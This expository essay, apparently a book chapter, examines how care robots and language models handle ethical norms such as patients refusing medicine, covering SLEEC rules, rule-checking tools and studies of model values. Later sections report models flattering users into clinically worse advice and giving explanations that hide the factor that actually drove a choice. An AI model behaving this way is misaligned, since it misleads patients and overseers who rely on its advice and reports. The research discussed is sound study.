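Mrs Brandt can check a plain instruction about when the machine should speak to her more easily than she can check a set of weights. A group at the University of York has built a method around such instructions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) calls them SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. People write the rules for the machine to follow, and software checks whether the machine could obey all of them at once.

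The method's working assumption is value pluralism. Townsend and colleagues begin with Ross's seven duties, which they don't rank, and add principles from bioethics, law, professional codes, religious teaching and local custom. Philosophers who think all of these derive from a single principle can still accept the list as true. The Andersons' software infers its principle from ethicists' verdicts, whereas SLEEC rules are meant to come from discussion among users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and members of the public.

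Designers already have general guidance. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) cite BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design and use of robots; IEEE 7000, a standard that describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design; and ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report outlining the ethical and social concerns that AI raises. In the EU, the AI Act and data protection law add binding duties. Calinescu and colleagues argue that high-level principles call for respect for privacy or autonomy without showing what this means for a particular machine. Someone still has to decide, for example, how many minutes a robot should wait before it calls for help.

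### Stand-ins for principles

Calinescu and colleagues propose a process with five stages:

1. The team lists what the machine can sense and do.
2. People with a stake in the machine turn principles into rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the machine.
5. Software checks whether the machine's design obeys them.

If the team can't repair a failure by going back to an earlier stage, it abandons the machine.

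No sensor can detect autonomy, so in the second stage Townsend and colleagues replace each principle with a proxy that the machine can observe or act on. The proxy for autonomy is assent, since a robot with speech recognition can register a yes. For privacy, it may be whether the curtains are closed while somebody is undressed.

Townsend and colleagues warn that a few rules about privacy don't capture everything that respect for privacy involves. Rules about assent are limited in the same way. If Mrs Brandt agrees to take her tablet just to stop the reminders, the machine records her assent, but she is hardly living by her own values.

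### The curtain rule

Their main example is a robot that helps people get dressed. To serve the user's autonomy, the starting rule is that the robot opens the curtains when she tells it to. But she may be undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. This refusal might upset her badly, so a further exception is that the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed, even if she is undressed.

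Each "unless" clause is a defeater, which suspends or replaces a rule in stated circumstances. A later defeater can override an earlier one. Townsend and colleagues also note how each clause affects the underlying principles. For example, keeping the curtains closed is good for privacy but bad for autonomy and psychological health, and opening them for a distressed user has the opposite effects.

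Anyone can read this rule and object to it. One objection is that it protects the user's privacy against her own instructions. The robot refuses a calm woman who wants the morning sun on her skin, but does as she asks if she becomes very upset. A better exception might have the robot tell her that she is undressed and then do as she says. Townsend and colleagues could accept this change, because they offer the rule as a demonstration and leave the trade-offs to the people concerned.

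They also accept that nobody can list every defeater in advance. Their example is that the curtains could safely be open at night if the lights are off. They advise stopping when further refinement no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule. Some moral conflicts may remain even then, and they don't expect more discussion to resolve all of them.

### A smoke alarm after a fall

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the checks with ALMI, a research project that programmed a wheeled robot with an arm to support a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona helped choose the robot's tasks. It helps cook a simple pasta dish and calls emergency support after a fall or a fire.

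Two of its rules concern these calls:

- When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Calinescu and colleagues give 4 minutes for the ban on calling in their table, but 3 in their discussion. The following calculation uses the table's figure.

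Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, so the robot may not call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute s, the robot must call by minute s + 2. It cannot obey both rules if this deadline falls before the ban ends:

s + 2 < 4, which is the same as s < 2.

If the alarm goes off in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot therefore has no permitted course of action. If it goes off after two and a half minutes, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until minute 4 and calling before minute 4.5, but this means doing nothing for 90 seconds during a possible fire. With a ban of 3 minutes, the robot would be unable to obey both rules only if the alarm went off in the first minute. Calinescu and colleagues describe the conflict as arising when an alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall. With either ban length, this includes some cases in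 which the ban delays the call but the robot can still meet the deadline.

They fix this by shortening the ban to 1 minute. A conflict would then require s + 2 < 1, which is impossible for any alarm after the fall, and the robot always has at least a minute left to call. Any ban shorter than 2 minutes would also work.

However, this repair shortens the person's protection from an unwanted call even when there is no fire. Someone who falls, isn't hurt and says "don't call anyone" is now protected for one minute instead of four. After that minute, the revised rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The team could instead have kept the four-minute ban and added a defeater that lifts it when the robot detects smoke. This would also remove the conflict, and the person's refusal would still hold for four minutes after an ordinary fall. Both repairs pass a consistency check, so people have to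 choose between them on moral grounds.

### No assent, but no refusal either

The original rule about falls has a worse fault. It uses assent as a stand-in for autonomy, so it forbids the robot to call for help when someone is unconscious and needs it most. An unconscious person can't assent, but she hasn't refused help either, so the ban has nothing to do with her wishes.

Calinescu and colleagues report this fault themselves. Their software found no permitted sequence of events in which the robot calls emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. They classify the rule as too restrictive and change the exception, so that the ban applies only if the person does not assent and is responsive. The robot then needs a way to detect responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. Combined with the shorter ban, the change gives these results:

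| What the person does after the fall | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes, call someone" | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Says "no, leave me" | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Says "what happened?" | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Lies unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The revised rule handles the unconscious person properly, but it still treats a dazed question like a refusal, because "does not assent" covers everything other than a yes. If the robot instead recorded whether the person had refused, the ban could apply only to someone who had said no. The team would still have to decide whether a person who has just hit her head is competent to refuse.

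A fault corrected in a rule can return when the rule is implemented. When Calinescu and colleagues describe how engineers would implement the revised rule, they again have the robot block the call unless the person assents, with an exception for smoke. A programmer who followed that description would reintroduce the original fault.

### What the checking tools detect

The tools look for four kinds of fault. Two rules conflict if the machine can't obey both in some situation, as with the smoke alarm and the fall. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it too. For example, a rule to call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm adds nothing to a rule to call within 2. A rule set is insufficient if it fails to prevent something people want to rule out, and over-restrictive if it prevents something the machine is supposed to do.

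One toolkit, SLEEC-TK, translates the rules into a mathematical description of timed processes and checks pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancies, so it can miss problems that involve three rules. Suppose Mrs Brandt's machine must tell the nurse about a refused tablet within an hour, must speak to Mrs Brandt before it contacts anyone, and must not speak to her while she is asleep. The machine can obey any two of these rules, but if she refuses the tablet and then sleeps for two hours, it can't obey all three.

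A tool called LEGOS-SLEEC analyses the whole set of rules at once. It turns them into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies them all. To test for over-restrictiveness, users enter something the machine must be able to do, such as calling for help when a person is unconscious. If no permitted sequence includes this, the rules are too strict. To test for insufficiency, users enter something the machine must never do. If the tool finds a permitted sequence in which it happens, the rules are insufficient. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) explains that the tool highlights the cause of each fault, and mentions a preliminary study with eight stakeholders.

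Once the rules are in order, other software can check a robot's design against them. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a robot that tries to finish its current task before it reacts to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and another two to get assent and call, which is one minute longer in total than the rule allows. The engineers can then see which part of the design to change.

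These checks are valuable because people are bad at spotting such cases by reading. But a consistent rule set can still be wrong. Suppose one rule tells a machine to report every refused tablet to Mrs Brandt's daughter within a minute, and another tells it never to mention the reports to Mrs Brandt. These rules don't conflict, and neither is redundant. The tool would flag them only if somebody had entered secret reports as something to prevent, and perhaps nobody would do that if the daughter and the manufacturer wrote the rules without Mrs Brandt.

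The tools also can't check whether the right people took part. Two technical and two non-technical stakeholders wrote ALMI's full set of 39 rules and 8 defeaters (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*). Four people can hardly represent everyone who might live with such a robot.

Calinescu and colleagues recognise that the people consulted may never agree, and they count cancelling the machine in that case as a positive outcome. This is sensible for a robot that nobody needs, but less convincing for one that detects falls, because without it a person who lives alone may lie on the floor until somebody visits. Cancellation avoids building a contested ranking of values into a machine, but the people who would have accepted that ranking lose the help.

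### Rules for refused medicine

The method has also produced rules for a case like Mrs Brandt's. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot whose user refuses a medicine. The robot's response depends on whether the medicine is critical to her health and how urgently she needs it.

| Medicine | Urgency | What the robot does |
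|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | High | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Any | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, after ten refusals in a row | Any | Calls support and restarts the count |

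The distinction between critical and urgent medicines is useful because it gives the user time to change her mind when a delay would do little harm. But if the medicine is critical, her refusal affects only the timing. The robot's decision depends on the medicine, the urgency and the number of refusals, but not on whether she understands the risk or why she is refusing. The Andersons' MedEthEx would accept an informed refusal that these rules override. Any justification for overruling a person must surely depend partly on her reasons and her understanding.

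Townsend and colleagues use these choices to show how a team could map a decision, without claiming that the choices are morally correct. They leave interviews with the people concerned to future work. They also suggest that rule writers use Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing as if they didn't know their own position in society. This might discourage a nurse from writing rules that mainly suit nurses. It would do less to settle disagreements about risk, because a nurse and a daughter could each imagine being the patient and still think they would want different things.

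Translating the rules into code changes some of them. The written two-hour rule covers moderate and low urgency, but the coded version covers only low urgency, so a robot running the code would respond to a moderately urgent antibiotic within a minute. The code also requires the robot to act within two hours, whereas the written rule requires it to wait two hours first. A consistency check would not reveal either change because the coded rules are consistent with each other, so somebody has to compare the code with the sentences that people agreed on.

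The same problem could arise when Mrs Brandt refuses her water tablet on Thursdays because of choir practice. Suppose her nurse has entered the tablet as not critical. As described in words, the rule counts consecutive refusals, so the robot would never call support, because she takes the tablet on Fridays. But the coded rule adds each refusal to the count and resets it only after the robot calls support. Unless another part of the software also resets the count whenever she takes a tablet, the robot would call support after about ten weeks of choir practice.

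### Degrees of undress and distress

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "undressed" and "highly distressed", but both conditions come in degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) turns such conditions into numbers between 0 and 1 using fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true.

For dressing, the user says how much each kind of garment counts towards being dressed. In one example, a top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt for 0.5, a dress for 1 and socks for 0.1, and the user considers herself dressed at 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers make 0.9, which is enough. A second pair of socks adds nothing, because only the highest score in each category counts. Because users set these numbers themselves, people with different ideas of modesty can use the same rule.

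For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It sorts each of these into three levels and applies rules such as "if she is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. The final score is an average of these values, weighted by how well the readings fit each rule. If they fit the rules for medium distress to a degree of 0.55 and those for high distress to a degree of 0.45, to take invented figures, the score is

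(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635.

Assadi and Inverardi's own example also ends at 0.635. Since they set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, the robot opens the curtains.

The calculation makes the threshold visible, so people can argue about it, but it doesn't show that the number measures distress. A woman with a fever may have a high temperature and a fast pulse without minding about the curtains, while another may be desperate for daylight and have normal readings. The robot again uses something it can measure in place of what matters, though it could ask the user how much she minds. Assadi and Inverardi haven't tested the scores on users, and they let the user choose the threshold for being dressed but not the one for distress.

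### Rules in a running robot

Checking rules in advance doesn't make a robot follow them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes software that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is working. It monitors the situation, determines which rules apply, and sends the robot any action they require, which overrides the robot's own plan. Engineers can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design in which each defeater switches on a different version of a task, but reports no tests.

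De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and eat properly in a rehabilitation centre. They ran 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software selected the expected action every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, so a patient wouldn't notice the delay. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses in the rules, but mostly stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of up to about 300 clauses.

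These are good results for the software, but they don't show that the rules do what their authors intended. The mealtime rule is an example. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds him, with these exceptions in order:

- unless he is asleep, in which case it wakes him gently
- unless he is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, in which case it lets him sleep and informs the nurse
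- unless he is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, in which case it alerts the nurse

Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, the last true exception decides what the robot does. De Sanctis and colleagues' formula works down the list of exceptions and stops at the first false one. If the patient is awake and his blood sugar is falling, the robot alerts the nurse under the definition, but under the formula it stops at "asleep", which is false, and only reminds him to eat.

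The 750 tests could not reveal this difference, because the expected answers followed the same formula as the software. Another part of the robot's program might still raise the alarm, since De Sanctis and colleagues want its ordinary programming to handle severe physical problems. Assadi and Inverardi do not use the word "unless" because they consider it ambiguous, and the mealtime rule suggests that they are right. The ambiguity does not show in the curtain rule, because under either interpretation the robot opens the curtains for a woman who is dressed and distressed.

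De Sanctis and colleagues also asked four experts to review the rules. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, and none took part as a patient or a nurse. They disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought the rule protected autonomy, but one argued that it only reflected a legal requirement, and the team adopted that view.

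The team also tried one of the rules on a real robot, which chose the right action for the situation. But this prototype doesn't yet handle time limits, so it could not follow ALMI's rules about smoke and falls, which depend on them.

### When consent changes

A person may agree to something and later withdraw her agreement. Calinescu and colleagues say that adapting a running machine to such changes is an unsolved problem, because the new rules may lack the guarantees that the old ones had. The same problem would arise if each user had her own weights or exceptions.

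Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, examine a conflict between two rules for a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The patient switches from full to partial tracking while the system is following her outdoors. One rule now requires the system to stop the outdoor tracking, but the other requires it to continue any tracking that has already started. An extended version of LEGOS-SLEEC found the conflict and identified both rules.

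Two experts in requirements engineering, the work of specifying what a system must do, then met the system's engineer to resolve it. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. Silva Junior and colleagues take this as evidence that their method helps people negotiate.

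It does show that the tool can reveal a hidden conflict. But the patient had withdrawn her consent to full tracking, and the solution was to keep collecting data about her anonymously. That is better than collecting it under her name, but it isn't what she asked for.

Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish non-negotiable "hard ethics", such as safety, from "soft ethics", such as autonomy and privacy, which allow trade-offs. This distinction already places the patient's safety above her say over the sensors. It also fits badly with their description of consent, which they trace partly to healthcare and data protection law. No patient took part in the meeting, where she might have asked why she should wear sensors that she can't turn off.

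## Can a language model serve people with different moral outlooks?

A care machine that runs on a language model has moral tendencies beyond the rules its care team wrote. The model acquired them from the text it learned from, and from later training in which people or programs rated its answers. Some developers publish the values they want their models to have. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which lists both autonomy and protection from harm as values to weigh. Listing them doesn't settle how much each should count when Mrs Brandt refuses her tablet.

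Language models differ in how aggressive their default treatment recommendations are. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two written cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). When the patient expressed no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 3.0, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Two cases are very few, but a company that switched suppliers could change how aggressively its machine recommends treatment without anyone deciding to.

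Researchers have studied these tendencies almost entirely through written questions and simulated conversations. They have not yet watched language models make such choices in people's homes.

### Three aims for a model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things a developer might want from a model whose users disagree about values:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
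- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular outlook on request, such as a religion, a moral theory or one person's values.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice because it encourages people to think instead of giving them one opinion. If Mrs Brandt asks whether to skip her tablet, the model could explain what skipping it does to her heart, why some people would accept that effect for an evening of singing, and why others would ask the nurse about a later dose.

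It is hard to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. Rawls's standard is stricter. Wide agreement alone does not meet it, since many people can agree on something that none of them has thought about carefully. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a model presents a weak view as equal to a strong one.

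A machine that has to act can't present a range, because by lunchtime it has either told the nurse or it hasn't. Copying the population's spread would be a strange way to choose. Suppose 70 percent of people want the nurse told about a skipped tablet and 30 percent don't. A machine that told her at random, 70 percent of the time, would do what its user wanted with a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

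A machine that always told the nurse would suit 70 percent of users, and one that asked each user beforehand could suit nearly all of them. Sorensen and colleagues also note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They see distributional pluralism as useful for other tasks, such as testing a survey before real people answer it.

That leaves steerable pluralism for action, as long as the care recipient does the steering, for instance through a value profile. A care machine may well need a different aim for each part of its work. On Monday it could talk through the options with Mrs Brandt, and on Thursday it could do what she decided. Reading all the options aloud every Thursday would be another way of nagging her.

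### How models weigh autonomy

Chandak and colleagues wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or discharging him. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each once. Each option had a score on each of the four principles of medical ethics: +1 if it promoted the principle, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. Chandak and colleagues then looked for the weights on the principles that best explained each decision-maker's choices, using the same kind of weighted sum as the kidney studies.

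Suppose accepting Mrs Brandt's refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and reporting it does the reverse. Accepting is then marked 2 higher than reporting on autonomy and 2 lower on beneficence, so a decision-maker will more often accept the refusal if autonomy has the larger weight.

Autonomy made up 43.7 percent of the total weight for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1 and 12.8 percent for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than 95 percent of individual physicians were.

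The exact shares are unreliable. When other physicians marked the options again, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the twelve models. The models' distances from the physicians were more stable, and GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest away. That distance doesn't prove those models wrong, because the physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and the study didn't ask any patients what they would have wanted.

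*PrinciplismQA* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It reports that most models score best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence, often putting a patient's choice or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. Extra training on medical material raised beneficence scores. Both results can be true because *PrinciplismQA* grades answers to questions about medical ethics, while Chandak and colleagues infer weights from models' choices. A model can explain respect for autonomy well and still recommend overriding it. The two studies also tested models of different ages.

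Who has to decide also matters. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models favoured beneficence about four times as strongly when the decision fell to an individual as when it fell to a committee, and they favoured autonomy more too. The fourfold estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 1.57 to 11.40, but it suggests that a model's record on hospital committee cases may be a poor guide to its behaviour in someone's home.

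### The same dilemma in other words

A language model usually gives the same answer when it is asked the same question again. For 11 of Chandak and colleagues' 12 models, all ten answers agreed in at least half of the dilemmas. The physicians were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five models 60 short questions three times each. Depending on the model, the answer was the same all three times for 85 to 100 percent of the questions. On average, any two models agreed in 79 percent of comparisons.

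This steadiness is welcome in one household, because Mrs Brandt can learn what her machine will do. It becomes a problem when a health service puts the same model into ten thousand homes. Ten thousand nurses would disagree about the harder refusals, so a patient could ask for another opinion, but the machines would all tend to give the same answer. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture.

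Rewording does little harm if the meaning stays the same. In three models that Chandak and colleagues tested, fewer than 9 percent of choices flipped after a paraphrase, compared with 3 percent when they reran the original. When they reversed the value-laden sentences, 23 percent flipped. They treat this as a sharp response to values, and it is sharp compared with the response to paraphrases, but about three quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after the moral content had changed.

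Language models' moral verdicts change more when a story is retold from another point of view than when its wording is lightly edited. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 everyday quarrels from Reddit. Small edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about as many as chance variation would, while retelling the quarrel from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. The instructions given with the story had the largest effect. The verdict stayed the same in only 35.7 percent of cases across three ways of asking, one of which requested the explanation before the verdict.

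*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five newer model families gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and paraphrase is an easier test than the changes in form that can occur in home care. There, a client's refusal may reach the model as "I'm not taking that today" or as a log entry recording that the client declined a diuretic. A maker should check that both lead to the same action.

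### Prompts, personas and internal steering

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of pluralism in health. It contains 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, drawn from surveys, opinion polls and collections of moral scenarios. One question is what a parent should do about an overweight 12-year-old who refuses to diet. To test for Overton pluralism, a program checks how many of the values listed for a situation appear in the model's answer. The list for "abstain from vaccination", for example, includes health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.

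Researchers have tried several ways to raise this figure. Shetty and colleagues added an instruction to be pluralistic. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, had a model invent six personas for each situation, each with its own core value and ethical theory, and then summarise what they said. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, changed the model's internal calculations. While a model processes text, it represents each piece of it as a long list of numbers, h. Zheng and colleagues look for a direction v in which these lists differ between texts that express a value and texts that oppose it, and they push the model that way:

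new h = old h + strength × v.

The model writes one draft for each of six relevant values, and a second model combines the drafts. The table gives the percentage of values covered.

| Model | No help | Instruction | Personas | Internal steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
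| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

Internal steering outperformed the plain instruction on all seven models. Personas outperformed it on only three, and for Gemma-7B and ChatGPT they did worse than using no method. No method covered half of the listed values, but these are mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

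Higher coverage doesn't always mean better advice. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tend to score higher. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the answer they rate as more pluralistic discusses cultural and religious beliefs about donation. The other answer recommends professional medical advice, which is what someone about to give away their only kidney needs.

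The ordinary training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to help it mention more values but hurt the variety of its answers to multiple-choice questions. In the VITAL tests, all eight models mentioned more values after this training, and seven gave less varied answers. Gemma-7B's coverage of values rose from 23.1 to 38.6 percent, while the entropy of its answers, a measure of their variety, fell from 1.54 to 0.33.

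Whether a model can adopt an outlook on request is the more relevant test for a machine that has to act. When given personas, six of the models did this correctly on 58 to 67 percent of VITAL's items. Most items offer only two or three options, so guessing would be right about 40 percent of the time. A care machine that misread its user's values in a third of cases would need frequent correction.

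Basu tested something closer to a care decision by adding a sentence about what the patient wanted, for instance that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The four models shifted their recommendations by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Their baseline recommendations differed by up to 1.5 points, so the choice of model could matter more than the patient's wishes. Statements about autonomy had the least effect, shifting recommendations by about 0.4 points. That is partly a fault of the measure, because a patient who wants to make her own decisions hasn't said whether she wants more treatment or less.

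Basu then tried six prompts on GPT-5.2 to make it more responsive. Having the model score each treatment against the patient's values, or first disclose its own default values, raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50 to 62.5 percent, which is one more success across eight conditions in a single patient case. Telling the model to list the patient's values before it reasoned made the average shift slightly smaller.

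### Guessing values from age and background

Instead of asking Mrs Brandt questions, a care system could tell the model that she is 81, retired and European. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach using 1,000 real people's answers to the World Values Survey. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions from a profile giving age, education, occupation and similar facts. The profile improved the predictions of five models.

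However, the predictions tended to make people look more typical of their group than they were. Zhong, Li and colleagues counted how often a person's predicted answers were closer to the group's average than their real answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions were closer for 83.2 percent of people, and GPT-5.1's for 80.8 percent. If most 81-year-olds want their families told about a fall, a machine built this way will tend to treat Mrs Brandt as if she did too.

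When a person is in the same room, a care system can ask about her values instead of guessing them from her age, although such a guess is often better on average than the developer's default.

Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced GPT-5.1's figure from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. But its predictions became less accurate, and slightly worse than when it knew nothing about the person. The conversations were about careers and investments, which may reveal little about someone's values. Describing the values directly is a more promising remedy. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports smaller errors with descriptions of people's values than with their age, gender, education or nationality. Once a model had the values, adding nationality made a modest difference.

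National labels do no better when a robot has to choose whom to help. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) collected 57,600 decisions from four models about whom a robot should assist first. In one care scenario, the robot must choose between a child and a grandparent who both face a night of distress. They compared the decisions with known differences between the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The models scored 0.086 on a scale where 1 means they put the countries in the right order every time and 0 means no relation.

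Telling the models to reason step by step sometimes made this worse. Only examples describing each country's usual preference and its exceptions helped consistently, as expected, because they nearly gave the models the answer. The country differences came from a survey about self-driving cars, so they are an uncertain guide to care. Even a robot that matched Japan's average preferences perfectly could be wrong about what the grandmother in its care prefers.

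### Respect and flattery

A machine that adapts to Mrs Brandt's values may end up telling her whatever she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A fairly simple way to tell respect from sycophancy is to check how the machine responds when she says she would rather skip the tablet. It may change what it does, but it should still give her the same account of what skipping does to her heart.

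Current models often fail at this. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases about older people, children and animals. A simulated user either asked a neutral question or asked for a clinically worse option, and the conversation ran for up to five turns. In cases that a model first answered well, asking for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1 percent of cases in its first answer, 42.0 percent after one follow-up and 70.2 percent by the fifth turn. Appeals to practical difficulty, such as a carer doubting that the right treatment was manageable, were especially effective.

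In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues compared a patient who asked for the worse option with an adult child who asked for it on the patient's behalf. The effect was about the same, and the models often didn't ask the child what the patient wanted. The child's influence is more troubling, because a capable patient has the right to choose the worse option for herself, but her child has no right to choose it for her. A model that explained the risk to the patient and then accepted her choice might therefore count as a failure in this test without having wronged her. If Mrs Brandt's daughter talks the machine into hourly reminders, it has deferred to the daughter when it should have deferred to Mrs Brandt.

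Claims of expertise make flattery more likely. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that in longer conversations, the odds of flattery were 2.62 times as high when the user appeared to be a physician. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that some models agreed with users more when they had a stored user profile in memory, though information about the user had no such effect in GPT 5.1. A care machine needs memory to learn anyone's values, so its makers can't avoid this risk by leaving memory out.

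Training a model to argue more consistently doesn't stop it from flattering users. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that sided with whichever person in a quarrel was telling the story. Training reduced this only from 45.3 to 44.0 percent, and made the model slightly more willing to accept the user's framing. Carefully chosen examples in the prompt reduced the flattery, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 percent of cases, up from 5.2. If Mrs Brandt and her daughter used such a model, each could come away from the same argument believing that it had agreed with her.

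### Explanations that miss the cause

Mrs Brandt could ask the machine why it told the nurse. In Basu's experiment, all four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, no matter how little their recommendations changed. A machine like this might answer warmly that it knows how much the choir means to her, even though the choir had almost no effect on its decision.

Researchers can check a model's explanation of a choice by changing one fact in the case and seeing whether the choice changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this test to a medical question. The patient's mental state had the largest effect on one Claude model's choices, 0.32 compared with 0.10 for the next factor, but it never appeared in the model's explanations, which often included facts that mattered much less. A hidden factor like this would be a serious problem in a care machine. The machine might make a report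 about Mrs Brandt because she seemed confused, but give her blood pressure as the reason.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that explanations from newer models do help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. The gain was 42.8 percent on a set of diabetes cases but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and about 7 percent of the leading models' explanations misled every observer. Explanations may therefore be least useful for moral choices, which Mrs Brandt has most reason to want explained.

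The makers could run the one-fact test themselves before selling the machine. They would give it Mrs Brandt's refusal twice, once with a clear account of the risk in her own words and once without, and see whether it called the nurse each time. They could also use the language model only for conversation and have the machine follow an explicit rule, approved by Mrs Brandt, to determine whom to call. The machine could then answer her question by naming the condition that triggered the call, and she could check that answer against the log.

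## What do older people, carers and the public want the machine to do?

Mrs Brandt can approve a rule for whom her own machine calls. But every machine comes with some behaviour built in, and her machine also affects her nurse, her daughter and the taxpayers who may fund it. Researchers have therefore asked more than 3,000 people how a care robot should treat someone who refuses medicine, exercise or help. People generally preferred a robot that accepts a capable person's refusal. They disagreed far more about how hard the robot may first press the person to change their mind, and whom it may tell afterwards.

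### Maria, Frank, Nina and Louis

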